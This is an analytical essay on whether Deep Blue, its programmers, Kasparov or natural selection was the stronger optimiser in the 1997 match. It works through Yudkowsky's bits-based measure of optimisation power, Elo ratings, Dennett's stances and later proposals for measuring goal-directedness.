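# Comparing chess programmers, a chess engine, a human champion and natural selection as optimisers

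## What are the four processes, and why is it unclear which to compare?

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, the next three were drawn, and he resigned the last after 19 moves. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for a photograph, *Deep Blue team after 1997 Deep Blue vs. Kasparov re-match* (1997), describes Deep Blue as the first computer system to defeat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Kasparov had won their earlier match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most experts expected him to win again. His Elo rating, a measure of playing strength in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, had climbed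 to 2820, his highest yet.

People disagreed about whose victory it was. The press mostly covered the match as man against machine, and *Newsweek* ran the headline "The Brain's Last Stand". Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, instead saw Kasparov's loss as a triumph for mankind, because people had mastered the technology that beat him. Kasparov came to a similar view, and in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) he called the result a human achievement by the IBM team and said that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

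We can make the disagreement more precise by asking who was the better optimiser. An optimisation process brings about outcomes that rank high on some criterion and would be unlikely to arise by chance. Its target is the set of outcomes at least as good, by that criterion, as the one it reached. A chess player who wins has hit a smaller target than one who draws, because the target for a draw includes all won games as well as all drawn ones. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed judging a process by how small a target it hits within the whole space of possible outcomes, measured in bits. To apply this measure to the match, we first have to specify a process and a criterion. At least four processes contributed to the result, and they were not all optimising the same thing.

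### Programmers, engine, champion, natural selection

The programmers searched for a machine. Feng-hsiung Hsu started in June 1985, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, with a chip that generated chess moves. He and Murray Campbell moved to IBM in 1989, where others joined them. From August 1996, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on testing the machine and developing its chess knowledge. Over twelve years, the programmers varied chip layouts, search procedures and the evaluation function, the part of an engine that scores a position without looking further ahead. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes one stretch of this work, on Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought. Its evaluation function had about 120 adjustable parameters, and the team looked for the values that made the machine's preferred moves best match the moves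 masters had played in 900 games.

Agreement with masters was the criterion for that one job, but the criterion for the whole project changed over the years. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer from Bell Laboratories, were made a thousand times faster. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, gives the later goal as beating the best human player in the world. The machines also became more expensive. The parts of the students' first machine were worth no more than about $1,000, while Kasparov put the price of the one that beat him at $10 million.

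The engine searched for moves by lookahead, which means examining possible continuations before choosing. As Hsu and colleagues explain, the program generates every move available in the position, then every reply, then every answer to each reply, and so on to some depth. The evaluation function scores the final positions, and the program works backwards from them, assuming that each side picks its best move, until it has a value for each move it could play now. Each further half-move multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six with a technique called alpha-beta pruning. No machine can search this way to the end of the game, because there are too many positions. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, takes a typical master game to last 84 half-moves with 38 legal choices at each, so the number of possible games has more than 130 digits.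 Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips, examined about 200 million positions a second and normally spent three minutes on a move, which comes to about 36 billion positions per move.

The engine's criterion was therefore the score its evaluation function returned at the edge of the search, which is a stand-in for winning. The two differed in the second game. Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov from the start, then made an error that allowed him to force a draw by perpetual check, a few half-moves deeper than its search could reach. Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned. Judged by the rules of chess, the engine hit the smallest target, a win, although one of the moves that led to it should have resulted in a draw.

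The champion, Kasparov, also searched for moves from the same positions and for the same prize, but with quite different resources. The American Physical Society puts his rate at about three positions a second, or about 540 in the time Deep Blue took to search 36 billion. Kasparov says a human player gains far more from judging a few moves correctly than from looking ever further ahead, although he remembers a game in 1999 in which he saw the winning position fifteen moves in advance. A player can manage with so few positions by drawing on thousands of patterns and opening moves, which used to take many years to absorb.

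Natural selection changes the frequencies of genes in a population. Variants whose bearers leave more descendants become more common, and over hundreds of millions of years this produced nervous systems, including the human brain. Strictly speaking, selection doesn't search for anything, because nothing in the process surveys the alternatives or looks ahead. Reproductive success is its criterion only in the sense that it determines which variants spread, and its resources are the organisms that lived, bred and died. Dennett (1971) adds in a footnote to *Intentional Systems* that selection acts directly on the gene, which he likens to a diagram rather than a design. The gene spreads because its bearer turns out to have a certain working design. Chess played no part in this process, which limits the parallel with programmers.

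### Two chains

The four processes form two chains. In one, programmers made an engine and the engine played. In the other, natural selection made a human brain, chess culture and training made that brain into a champion's, and the champion played. A builder is a process that produces a system, and the built system then acts without its builder. Build time is when the system is made, and run time is when it acts.

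Richard Dawkins drew the parallel between the chains in *The Selfish Gene*, in a passage that the newsletter *swap's musings* reproduces. He writes that a chess computer in the middle of a game "is on its own", and the programmer can only set it up beforehand as well as possible. Genes, likewise, can only set up in advance the bodies that carry them. Bibliomania's *Chapter-by-Chapter Analysis* of the book explains that genes act too slowly to do more, because they work by controlling protein synthesis, which takes months, whereas an animal has to act from moment to moment. So genes build a nervous system, which makes the decisions. A programmer could in principle play a move during a match, but the rules forbid it.

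The chains are less tidy than this suggests. The second has an extra link, because nobody is born a champion, and Kasparov partly trained himself. He describes a player's study of his own decisions as a kind of self-programming that can upgrade the software but not the hardware. In the first chain, the IBM team altered Deep Blue between games, so build time and run time alternated during the match. The team also drew on other people's work. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed the method of working backwards through a tree of moves, Claude Shannon adapted it to chess, and human masters played the 900 games. Ensmenger argues that software always consists of people and practices as well as code. If he is right, "the programmers" is a convenient name for a group with no clear boundary. Both chains also begin with natural selection, because it produced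 the programmers' brains as well as the champion's.

The four processes form six possible pairs, and the match directly compared only one, the engine and the champion. Those two had the same task and the same time limits, and each was trying to beat the other. Comparing the programmers with Kasparov means comparing a team's twelve years of engineering with one man's hours at the board, or with those hours plus his years of training. The programmers and natural selection have similar roles in the chains that led to the two players, but they worked on different materials, by different criteria, over periods that differ by a factor of many millions. Any of these comparisons might be useful for some purpose, but it is easy to start with one and end with another. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov does not by itself show that the programmers are better at chess than Kasparov, or that engineering is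 a stronger optimiser than evolution.

### One machine, several true descriptions

Even for the engine alone, one can describe what it did at more than one level, treating it as circuits, as a program, as a player, or as the work of a design team. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of levels of description in 1971, using a chess computer as his example. He asked how an opponent might predict its next move and identified three strategies, which he called stances.

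To predict a move from the physical stance, one uses the machine's actual state and the laws of nature to trace the electrical input through the hardware to the resulting move. Dennett thinks this would work in principle but would be pointless labour in practice, except when something has broken. For example, anyone can predict that an unplugged computer will not reply.

From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that each part does what it is designed to do. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions to work out the move. The stance has several levels, because the smallest parts in the description may be transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or units that generate strategies and test their consequences.

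To predict a chess computer's move from the intentional stance, one works out the most rational move given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules, and the information it has about the position. In effect, one treats it as a capable human opponent. Dennett observed that the best chess computers of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict in any other way. For him, treating a computer as having beliefs and desires meant only that this method predicts its behaviour, and he left aside whether it "really" has them.

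A move in the second game of 1997 has been described from two of the stances. Deep Blue played a quiet bishop move, Be4, where many programs would have tried to win material with a queen move. Kasparov could not believe that a machine had found it, and he described the computer as a player, saying that in this game it had shown "a very human sense of danger". Schaeffer and Plaat describe the same event as programmers would. The search first rated the queen move highest, but the move's score dropped as deeper lines revealed how much Kasparov would get in return for the material. The program searched for about fifteen minutes instead of the usual three, and ended by rating the bishop move highest. A third account, in terms of voltages in 480 chips, must exist too, though nobody has written it out.

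These accounts are compatible. The program preferred the bishop move because it scored higher, and it scored higher because the queen move would have given Kasparov counterplay, which is what a human player would mean by danger. Dennett says that one can switch stances at will without inconsistency, taking the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, likewise described the design stance as a complement to the other two in his notes (McCarthy 1990, in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*).

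If all the descriptions are true, we need some reason other than truth to choose one. Dennett's reason is practical, since an opponent, a redesigner and a repairman want to predict different things. Someone comparing optimisers has a different purpose, and the description that makes prediction easiest may not serve it. The choice also affects the result of the comparison. Saying "It was only circuits carrying out instructions" seems to leave the engine with no achievement of its own. But *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum essay, points out that the physical stance could in principle predict humans as completely as anything else, so the same reasoning would leave Kasparov with no achievement either. When we describe the engine as a mechanism, like an alarm clock, and the champion as a thinker, most of the contrast comes from describing them at different levels.

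The design team differs from the other levels because describing the match as the team's work covers a longer stretch of events, from 1985 onwards, with the machine as one part of it. Dennett's argument shows how easily one moves from the shorter stretch to the longer. An opponent who expects the machine to play the most rational move assumes that it is well designed, and when such predictions come true, Dennett counts it as a success for the program's designers. He makes the same point about living things, whose behaviour we can predict from their needs because natural selection has shaped them. What looks like a good choice by the machine or the organism is therefore also evidence that the designers or natural selection shaped it well.

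That leaves two candidates for whose optimisation counts, the engine's and its builders'. The argument for the engine is that Deep Blue chose the moves. Its builders could only watch during a game, and the search that produced Be4 ran after their work was done. The argument for the builders is that they created the search, the chips and the evaluation function, and the engine merely carried out what they had put there. Yudkowsky's remark about Deep Blue partly supports both answers. He wrote that the programmers do their optimisation once, while the engine has to optimise every game as a new problem.

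## How can optimisation at chess be put in numbers?

Yudkowsky's measure is a natural place to start because it makes no mention of what the optimiser is made of. It needs a list of possible outcomes, a ranking of them by some criterion, and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimisation takes place. If p is the baseline probability of the target, then

optimisation power = log₂(1/p) bits.

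Each halving of p adds one bit. In *Optimization*, a post from earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky says that an optimiser with 20 bits of power can hit a one-in-a-million target.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* worked through a puzzle with eight possible states, of which six are equally bad, one is better, and one is best. Suppose that without a solver each state is equally likely. A solver that reaches the best state scores log₂(8) = 3 bits, because only one of the eight states is that good. Reaching the second-best state scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Reaching a bad state scores 0 bits, because all eight are at least that good.

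The states need not be equally likely. If the puzzle reached its best state half the time on its own, the same success would be worth only one bit. The number of bits therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and in chess we have to choose that baseline ourselves.

### Forty moves in bits

The simplest baseline for chess is a player who picks legal moves at random. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. If exactly one is best, a player who finds it scores log₂(35), or about 5.1 bits. This is the maximum for a typical position, so a player who found the best move forty times in a row would score about 205 bits. With Ensmenger's figures of 38 choices and 42 moves a side, the maximum is about 220 bits.

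Usually the score should be lower, because several moves are equally good. Every move leads to a position that is won, drawn or lost if both sides play perfectly. If ten of the 35 moves lead to drawn positions and the rest to lost ones, playing any of the ten scores only 1.8 bits.

The measure's ceiling leaves little room between the scores of a champion and an engine. Suppose we can rank all 35 moves strictly from best to worst in every position, an assumption that favours the measure. Some invented players would then score as follows over forty moves.

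| Player | Total bits |
|---|---|
| Finds the best move every time | 205 |
| Finds the best move 24 times and the second-best 16 times | 189 |
| Finds the best move 39 times and the worst move once | 200 |
| Picks at random (average) | 53 |

The second player scores only 8 per cent below perfect, because choosing the second-best move instead of the best lowers the score by exactly one bit. The third player scores even higher, although a single worst move, such as giving away the queen, will usually lose the game. Even the random player gets 53 bits, since any move ranks above some of the others.

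A ranking records the order of the moves but not how much worse each one is than the best. In a quiet position, the second-best move may be worse by a hundredth of a pawn, while in a sharp one it may lose at once. Deep Blue and Kasparov both nearly always chose moves near the top of the ranking, so a total based on ranks would barely reflect the few decisions that settled their match.

A stronger baseline would spread them out. If half of all masters would find a certain move, it's worth one bit, and if only one in a hundred would, it's worth 6.6 bits. Yudkowsky thinks people already judge solutions in roughly this way. They give an obvious solution little credit because their own minds supply it without apparent effort, and he offers this as one reason people say machines still aren't intelligent. This baseline is much more useful than random moves for comparing grandmasters with engines,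 but its numbers would depend on which masters we asked, and would fall as masters improved.

### Ratings and the quality of moves

Chess players use a number that avoids ranking moves altogether. As Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, recounts, Arpad Elo developed his rating system in the United States in the 1950s, and the World Chess Federation has used it since 1971. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

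E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A rating lead of zero gives an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Inverting the formula gives the lead D that would produce a score E: D = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1−E)). Deep Blue scored 3½ points in six games, or 0.583 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. Adding this to Kasparov's rating of 2820 gives Deep Blue a performance rating of about 2880.

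Six games are too few to establish with any confidence which player was stronger. Using the spread of the six results as a rough guide to chance variation, a 95 per cent interval for the machine's strength runs from about 160 points worse than Kasparov to about 350 points better. Including the 1996 match would put Kasparov ahead by 6½–5½, although he played an earlier version of the machine that year.

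Elo ratings, like bits, are logarithmic. Every 120 rating points or so doubles the ratio of points won to points lost, which is one bit on a scale of odds, so Deep Blue's 58 rating points come to about half a bit. Elo compares a player with an opponent, while the 205 bits compare a player with someone moving at random.

Engines have since become much stronger than people. In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, had a rating of about 2840, while the strongest engines were rated above 3600 on the computer chess lists. If these ratings were on the same scale, a gap of 760 points would mean that Carlsen could expect to score about one point in eighty games. But humans earn their ratings against humans and engines earn theirs against engines, often with different time limits, and only differences within each pool of players are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would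 not change any prediction about engine matches. Engines are certainly stronger, but the size of the gap is uncertain because few serious games now connect the two pools.

Regan also recalls that in 1990 Hsu's team forecast a rating of 3400 for a machine that examined a billion positions a second and so reached a basic depth of 14 or 15 half-moves. Deep Blue ran at a fifth of that speed.

Researchers can use a strong chess program to check a player's moves. This lets them compare players who never met and judge how someone played in a game decided by the other side's blunder, neither of which is possible with ratings. In 2006, the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the engine Crafty to analyse the games fourteen world champions played in their title matches. They skipped the first eleven moves, which players often know by heart, and had Crafty search each later position to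 a depth of 12 half-moves. They then averaged the difference in evaluation between Crafty's choice and the champion's. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, did best, losing around a tenth of a pawn per move.

Unlike a ranking, this method measures how much each mistake worsens a player's position. Its weakness is that Crafty played less well than the best of the champions, so some of their supposed errors may have been Crafty's own. Guid and Bratko replied in later work that the order of the champions changed little with search depth. They also tried to correct for Capablanca's preference for simple positions, in which anyone makes fewer mistakes, by estimating how difficult each position was.

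Regan began working on the problem after accusations of cheating at the 2006 world championship match. With Guy Haworth, he used a stronger engine and fitted two numbers to a player's moves, one for sensitivity to small differences in value and one for consistency in avoiding large errors. They calibrated these on games by players with known Elo ratings, so that they could estimate a rating from a set of moves. In their data, players with the same rating made moves of similar quality in different decades, which suggests that ratings had hardly inflated. However, the method relies on an engine's evaluations, and when two equally strong engines evaluate a move differently, nobody can be sure which is right.

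### Bits of program and bits of play

These numbers don't apply directly to the programmers, who chose a program and played no moves, but their choice could also be measured in bits. Suppose each of the 120 or so parameters in Deep Thought's evaluation function could take ten values, and only one combination was best. Finding it would count as about 399 bits of optimisation, almost twice the maximum for a forty-move game.

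The 194-bit difference between the programmers' 399 bits and the engine's 205 doesn't show that the programmers optimised more, because the two totals measure different things. The programmers' total is based on settings of a program, judged by agreement with masters' moves, while the engine's is based on moves, judged by how good they are. If each parameter could take a hundred values instead of ten, the programmers' total would double to 797 bits, even if the machine played exactly the same chess.

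Yudkowsky objected to such comparisons in *Optimization* for a different reason, because the programmers made their effort once and Kasparov had to make his in every game. He would therefore compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, and the programmers, perhaps together with the economy that built the hardware, only with something like natural selection. Besides the difference in effort that he describes, the bits also count different things.

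We can judge both the programmers and the engine by game results. The target could be a score of 3½ or better in six games against Kasparov under the 1997 conditions. Let p be the chance that a program picked at random would reach the target, and q the chance that a player picking moves at random would. The programmers then get log₂(1/p) bits and the engine gets log₂(1/q). Subtracting these figures is valid because both refer to the same event, but the difference, log₂(q/p), depends only on how the two kinds of random choice compare. It would be the same for any pair of processes that achieved this result.

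To compare optimisers, we have to specify the baseline as well as the outcome. If we measure both the engine and its programmers by how much better the result was than random moves would have produced, they get the same number of bits, because the result is the same. We can use a shared scale to rank Deep Blue against another player, but not to divide the credit between Deep Blue and the people who built it.

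The number also varies greatly with the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a player exactly as strong as Kasparov, who wins a quarter of the games, draws half and loses a quarter. That player would score 3½ or better about 39 per cent of the time, so Deep Blue's result was worth only 1.4 bits. Against a baseline of random moves, it would be worth far more, possibly hundreds of bits, though the chance of random moves doing as well is too small to measure by experiment.

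Measuring optimisation by results also limits how many bits a player can be credited with. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin shouldn't land heads. The AI could vaporise the coin and then build enormous machinery to make sure it was gone, and it would still get about one bit. Similarly, a win against an equal player is worth 2 bits by the figures above, whether the game was close or one-sided.

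Regan describes ratings as a benchmark for a whole system, grounded in human competition, and asks whether such benchmarks should include human skill at writing software. An Elo rating includes that skill without identifying it, because a given gain in strength raises an engine's rating equally whether it comes from better programming or faster chips.

### Rare is not the same as difficult

Most of the objections to Yudkowsky's measure appeared within days, in the comments on his two posts. A commenter called Toby described two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only all zeros or all ones qualify, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Millions of times more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but Toby thought this task was plainly harder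 because a few lines of code could do the first.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because the short program comes to mind at once. It would be the harder of the two for someone who had to submit random strings and learned only whether each one passed. He concluded that impressiveness is a more complicated idea than optimisation and has to be built out of it.

This reply supports the arithmetic, but it means that bits don't measure some of what the word "power" suggests. Two chess positions might each have 35 legal moves, only one of which wins. In one position the winning move gives checkmate immediately, and in the other it forces checkmate in twelve. Both moves are worth 5.1 bits, although a beginner can find the first and many strong players would miss the second. A comment in *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum discussion from 2012, makes the same point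 with computing problems. If a subtraction and a hard logic puzzle are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator seems as powerful as a machine that solves every such puzzle.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, put the objection more generally in reply to *Optimization*. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the ground slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if there is no slope or the slope misleads. Yudkowsky answered that one could choose a different baseline, giving more weight to the places where a searcher would look first. Another commenter proposed converting the hard space into an easy one before comparing them. Legg replied that listing the options in order of desirability would do this, but that anyone who can write that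 list has already solved the problem.

He added that only a strong believer in the "no free lunch" theorems could deny his point. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) summarise these theorems in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. If every way of assigning a given set of values to the options is equally probable, no search method does better than any other on average. They argue against that assumption and propose a different weighting of problems, under which some methods have an advantage.

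The values of chess moves are not random, and alpha-beta pruning exploits their structure to return the same move as a full search with far less work. Both searches get the same score in bits for that move. I think Legg is right about this. Bits measure how rare a result would be under the baseline, so we need a second number to measure how hard it was to find.

### Trials, repetitions and solved games

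A commenter called Tim also complained that the formula leaves out how many options the optimiser tried. Given unlimited time, a program that checks every option gets the maximum score. Yudkowsky's remedy was to measure intelligence separately, by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, which raises problems about how to count those resources.

In the 2012 discussion, a defender of the measure argued that time already counts indirectly, because the score depends on the outcome achieved, and a machine that is still checking options when its time runs out has achieved nothing. The critic replied that exhaustive search gets different scores when it runs for ten minutes and for ten years, so the search method has no score of its own. By the end, they nearly agreed that the score belongs to a whole system, meaning the program together with its hardware, power supply and time allowance.

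This is good enough for the match because the games are timed. A machine that tried to search every game to the end would lose on time and score zero. Deep Blue's result applies to a particular program running on its own chips under the match's time limits, and the same program on a desktop computer would count as a different competitor.

A different problem is that repetition raises the total. If the solver of the eight-state puzzle solves it twice, the two runs together have 64 possible results and only one is best, so its total is 6 bits. The commenter who devised the puzzle found it odd that a machine should become more powerful by being switched on again. The problem is worse in chess, where a random player averages 53 bits a game in the table above. A thousand random games would total 53,000 bits, more than two hundred perfect games would.

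The addition is correct, because the improbabilities of independent events multiply and their logarithms therefore add. The commenter's solution was to distinguish the pressure a system exerts on a particular occasion, which adds up across occasions, from its power, which is the number of bits to expect from it on a single occasion. Averaging over many attempts also guards against luck. A solver that usually reaches the best state might reach the second-best in two of its first three attempts. It would then have collected 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.3, which underrates it. The six games of 1997 are also a small sample and could mislead in the same way.

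Repetition also affects any comparison with the programmers, because the engine's total grows with every game it plays, while the programmers' bits, which are counted over programs, do not change. Unless the number of games is agreed, either can be given the higher total.

Solved games raise the question of whether a perfect player has any optimisation power. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that they had solved checkers. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and their program, Chinook, could no longer lose from the normal starting position. When a commenter argued that Yudkowsky should take account of how difficult a search is, Yudkowsky replied with a consequence he evidently meant as absurd, that checkers would now require no optimisation power because a program could play it as mechanically as water runs downhill.

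Other readers objected that a process can still be an optimisation when the solution is known. One comment called the checkers program the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, even if it wasn't the most efficient. The definition supports them, because the baseline describes what would happen with no optimiser present, and random play is just as bad at checkers as it was before 2007. Knowing how Chinook chooses its moves makes its success unsurprising, but it doesn't make the same result more likely without Chinook. If someone solved chess, Deep Blue's optimisation in bits would stay the same, except where the solution changed our ranking of its moves.

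A more technical objection is that the measure isn't enough to tell us which of two optimisers produced an outcome. It is based on how likely chance is to produce an outcome at least as good, much like a p-value in statistics. One commenter imagined a case in which any optimiser present would be sure to achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits would then be evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance produces one that good only once in 1,024 tries. Likewise, to decide whether a grandmaster or an engine chose a series of moves, we need to know how probable those moves are for each of them, not just for a random player.

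### What later measures repair

Two linked reviews in 2023 were attempts to turn the idea into a proper theory. The second, *Optimisation Measures*, gives a corrected form of Yudkowsky's measure. It replaces simple counting with a default distribution, which describes what happens if nobody optimises. It also scores an action by the average number of bits across its possible outcomes, so a single lucky result no longer counts as proof of strength.

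The harder problem is that Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes. If wins, draws and losses each have a baseline probability of one third, a win is worth 1.58 bits, a draw 0.58 and a loss nothing. A player who always draws averages 0.58 bits and scores 50 per cent. A player who wins 45 per cent of games and loses the rest averages 0.71 bits, and so counts as the stronger optimiser despite scoring only 45 per cent.

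Near-ties cause a similar problem. If the best of 35 moves is better than the next by the smallest margin, finding it counts as 5.1 bits. If the two moves are equal, finding either counts as 4.1 bits, so a difference that may have no effect on the game changes the result by a whole bit.

To avoid such results, the review works with utilities, numbers that express how much better one outcome is than another, and lists what a good measure should satisfy:

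- It should change smoothly, without jumps.
- It should not change if one multiplies all the utilities by a positive number.
- It should not change if one adds the same number to all of them.
- It should be zero when expected utility is the same as under the default.
- It should be higher whenever expected utility is higher.
- Its value for a mixture of two actions should be the matching average of their separate values.

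A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. The review proves that any measure satisfying the first six conditions is expected utility, with the default set to zero and some choice of unit. For chess, this could be the average score minus the score expected by default, which is sensible but hardly a new discovery about optimisation. The proof doesn't strictly rule out an interesting choice of unit, but the review calls it moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven conditions.

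Other measures are possible if one of the six conditions is dropped, and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the last. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved. If wins, draws and losses are equally likely by default, a player with an expected score of 50 per cent gets zero bits, however many games end in draws, and one with 75 per cent gets about 0.3 bits. This removes the anomaly above, but under the formula as the review writes it, a player certain to win every game would get an infinite number of bits.

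Other repairs did worse. One, from the first of the two reviews, weighted each outcome by how much better it was than the worst one. Adding a catastrophe with no chance of happening to the list of outcomes could then push the score as low as one liked. Alex Altair's 2012 proposal measures the gain in expected utility as a proportion of its starting value. If a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a rise from 50 to 75 per cent is a gain of one half. Counting them as 1, 0 and −1 instead changes nothing about the game, but it makes the starting value zero and the proportion undefined.

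The review ends with doubts about its search for a measure of optimisation. Utility may already be the right measure, the order of outcomes may be all that matters, or the search may need to start from a definite use. The Elo system started from such a use. Tournament players wanted a number that predicted results, and its predictions could be checked against twenty thousand games. No comparable test exists for the claim that one process applied more bits of optimisation than another, and I suspect this is why it has been so hard to choose between the proposals.

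Later work has moved from how unlikely a result is towards how well a goal explains behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, begin with a supposed goal and build a model of players who pursue it with every degree of competence, while behaving as randomly as that competence allows. They find the model that best predicts the observed choices and calculate how much better it predicts them than uniformly random choice would. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets one bit, and one that does so 80 per cent of the time gets 0.28. (They use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19.)

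For chess, the highest possible score under this measure is again the sum of the logarithms of the number of options, or about 5.1 bits a move. Rescaling the utilities does not change the score, and the measure takes account of how much is at stake in each choice. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent in a small grid. The score fell as they made the agent act more randomly. It also fell as they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

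They acknowledge several limits. The calculation may be impractical for large problems, and chess is a very large one. The score depends on which goal and variables one examines, and larger problems allow higher scores. It also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a player who always chose the worst move would score the same as one who always chose the best. They note that a minus sign would fix this, but they left it out for simplicity.

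*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether any such score can be objective, arguing that it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett said something similar about treating a computer as a player. Whether an engine counts as an optimiser is a separate question from what its score is.

Two papers from 2026 set optimising power in advance instead of measuring it. Both are about what happens when an AI system pursues a goal that its designers specified imperfectly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, zero power leaves the baseline probabilities unchanged, and increasing power concentrates them on the outcomes the system values most. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* starts from a uniform choice among policies and uses optimisation pressure to limit how far the system may depart from it.

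Engine programmers could build a dial of this kind by making an engine choose moves at random at one end and play its best move at the other. But we could not tell from a setting on Deep Blue's dial which setting on Kasparov's was equal to it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* allows more than one way of concentrating probability, so two optimisers can have the same power parameter and behave differently. To find out which settings matched, we would have to have the players play each other and count the results.

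## Is the engine an optimiser itself, or only a product of optimisation?

Comparing Deep Blue with its programmers as optimisers makes sense only if the machine did some optimising of its own. If it merely carried out theirs, there would be no second optimiser to compare with them, and Kasparov's defeat would be due entirely to twelve years of engineering.

A chess engine's good results don't settle whether it is an optimiser itself, because a bottle cap gets good results too. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) uses this example against a common type of definition, on which a system optimises something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system were missing or doing something random. Yudkowsky's measure in bits is of this type. A cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, but it is only a rigid object, and whoever designed it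 did the optimising. Filan also points out that without his liver he would die and stop earning, so on such a definition his liver optimises his bank balance.

The definition can also miss real optimisers. Filan later found such cases in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* by adapting a thought experiment from philosophy about moral responsibility. A chess version might have a second Deep Blue ready to take over if the first one failed. Removing the first machine would then not change the result, even though that machine would have searched for every move it played.

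A table of stored moves falls between the engine and the bottle cap, and is useful for testing definitions. Suppose someone ran Deep Blue on every legal position, wrote down the move it chose each time, and threw the machine away. The table would be impossibly large, though engines do store moves for openings and for endings with few pieces. It would play exactly as Deep Blue did without examining any continuations.

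### Four tests

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky says it is useful to think of a process as optimising when its goals predict what will happen better than its internal state and exact actions do. For someone playing Deep Blue, it is much easier to foresee that the machine will win than to foresee its moves or the final position. To know where billiard balls will stop, one normally has to work out every collision. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that there must be no better description that leaves out optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing.

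Deep Blue passes this test for anyone playing against it. The lookup table also passes, because it plays the same moves. Even someone who owns the table and can look up each reply doesn't know what the opponent will play, so they can still predict the winner more easily than the final position. The bottle cap fails because its shape and stiffness explain everything it does.

Yudkowsky accepts that the verdict depends on who is predicting, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict even people as mechanisms. Filan objects that we may want to know whether a program is optimising when we have its source code and can compute its behaviour, and the test fails in that case. A person who could trace all 36 billion positions behind a move would have to stop calling Deep Blue an optimiser, although the machine would not have changed. One commenter on Filan's post accepted this consequence and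 argued that things seem like agents only until we understand them. The reply was that an optimisation algorithm remains one even when someone understands it completely and can reproduce it at will.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer, given enough time. A bottle cap does not meet this definition, because it only keeps the water inside the bottle, and a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

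To apply this test to chess, we have to include the board and the opponent in the system. Deep Blue would beat a club player from the normal starting position, and would probably still win if someone removed one of its pawns. Against Kasparov, who was steering the game towards the opposite result, it won two games out of six. The same machine is therefore part of a strong optimising system in one match and a weak one in another. The full table would work equally well with a missing pawn, because it has an entry for every position, but a table listing only the moves of one planned game would be useless after the first departure from the plan.

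Flint also asks whether a system is retargetable, meaning that a microscopic change could make it head just as reliably for a different target. Reversing one sign in Deep Blue's evaluation function would make it seek out the positions it now avoids, but to make the table play for a loss, someone would have to rewrite nearly every entry.

He is reluctant to say which part of a system is the optimiser, and compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. But he allows that some systems divide fairly cleanly, such as a robot and the vase it is moving, and an engine and a chessboard divide in the same way. He also says that natural selection may explain how a tree came to exist but doesn't drive that particular tree's growth. Similarly, Deep Blue's search explains why it made a particular move, even though its programmers are the reason it existed.

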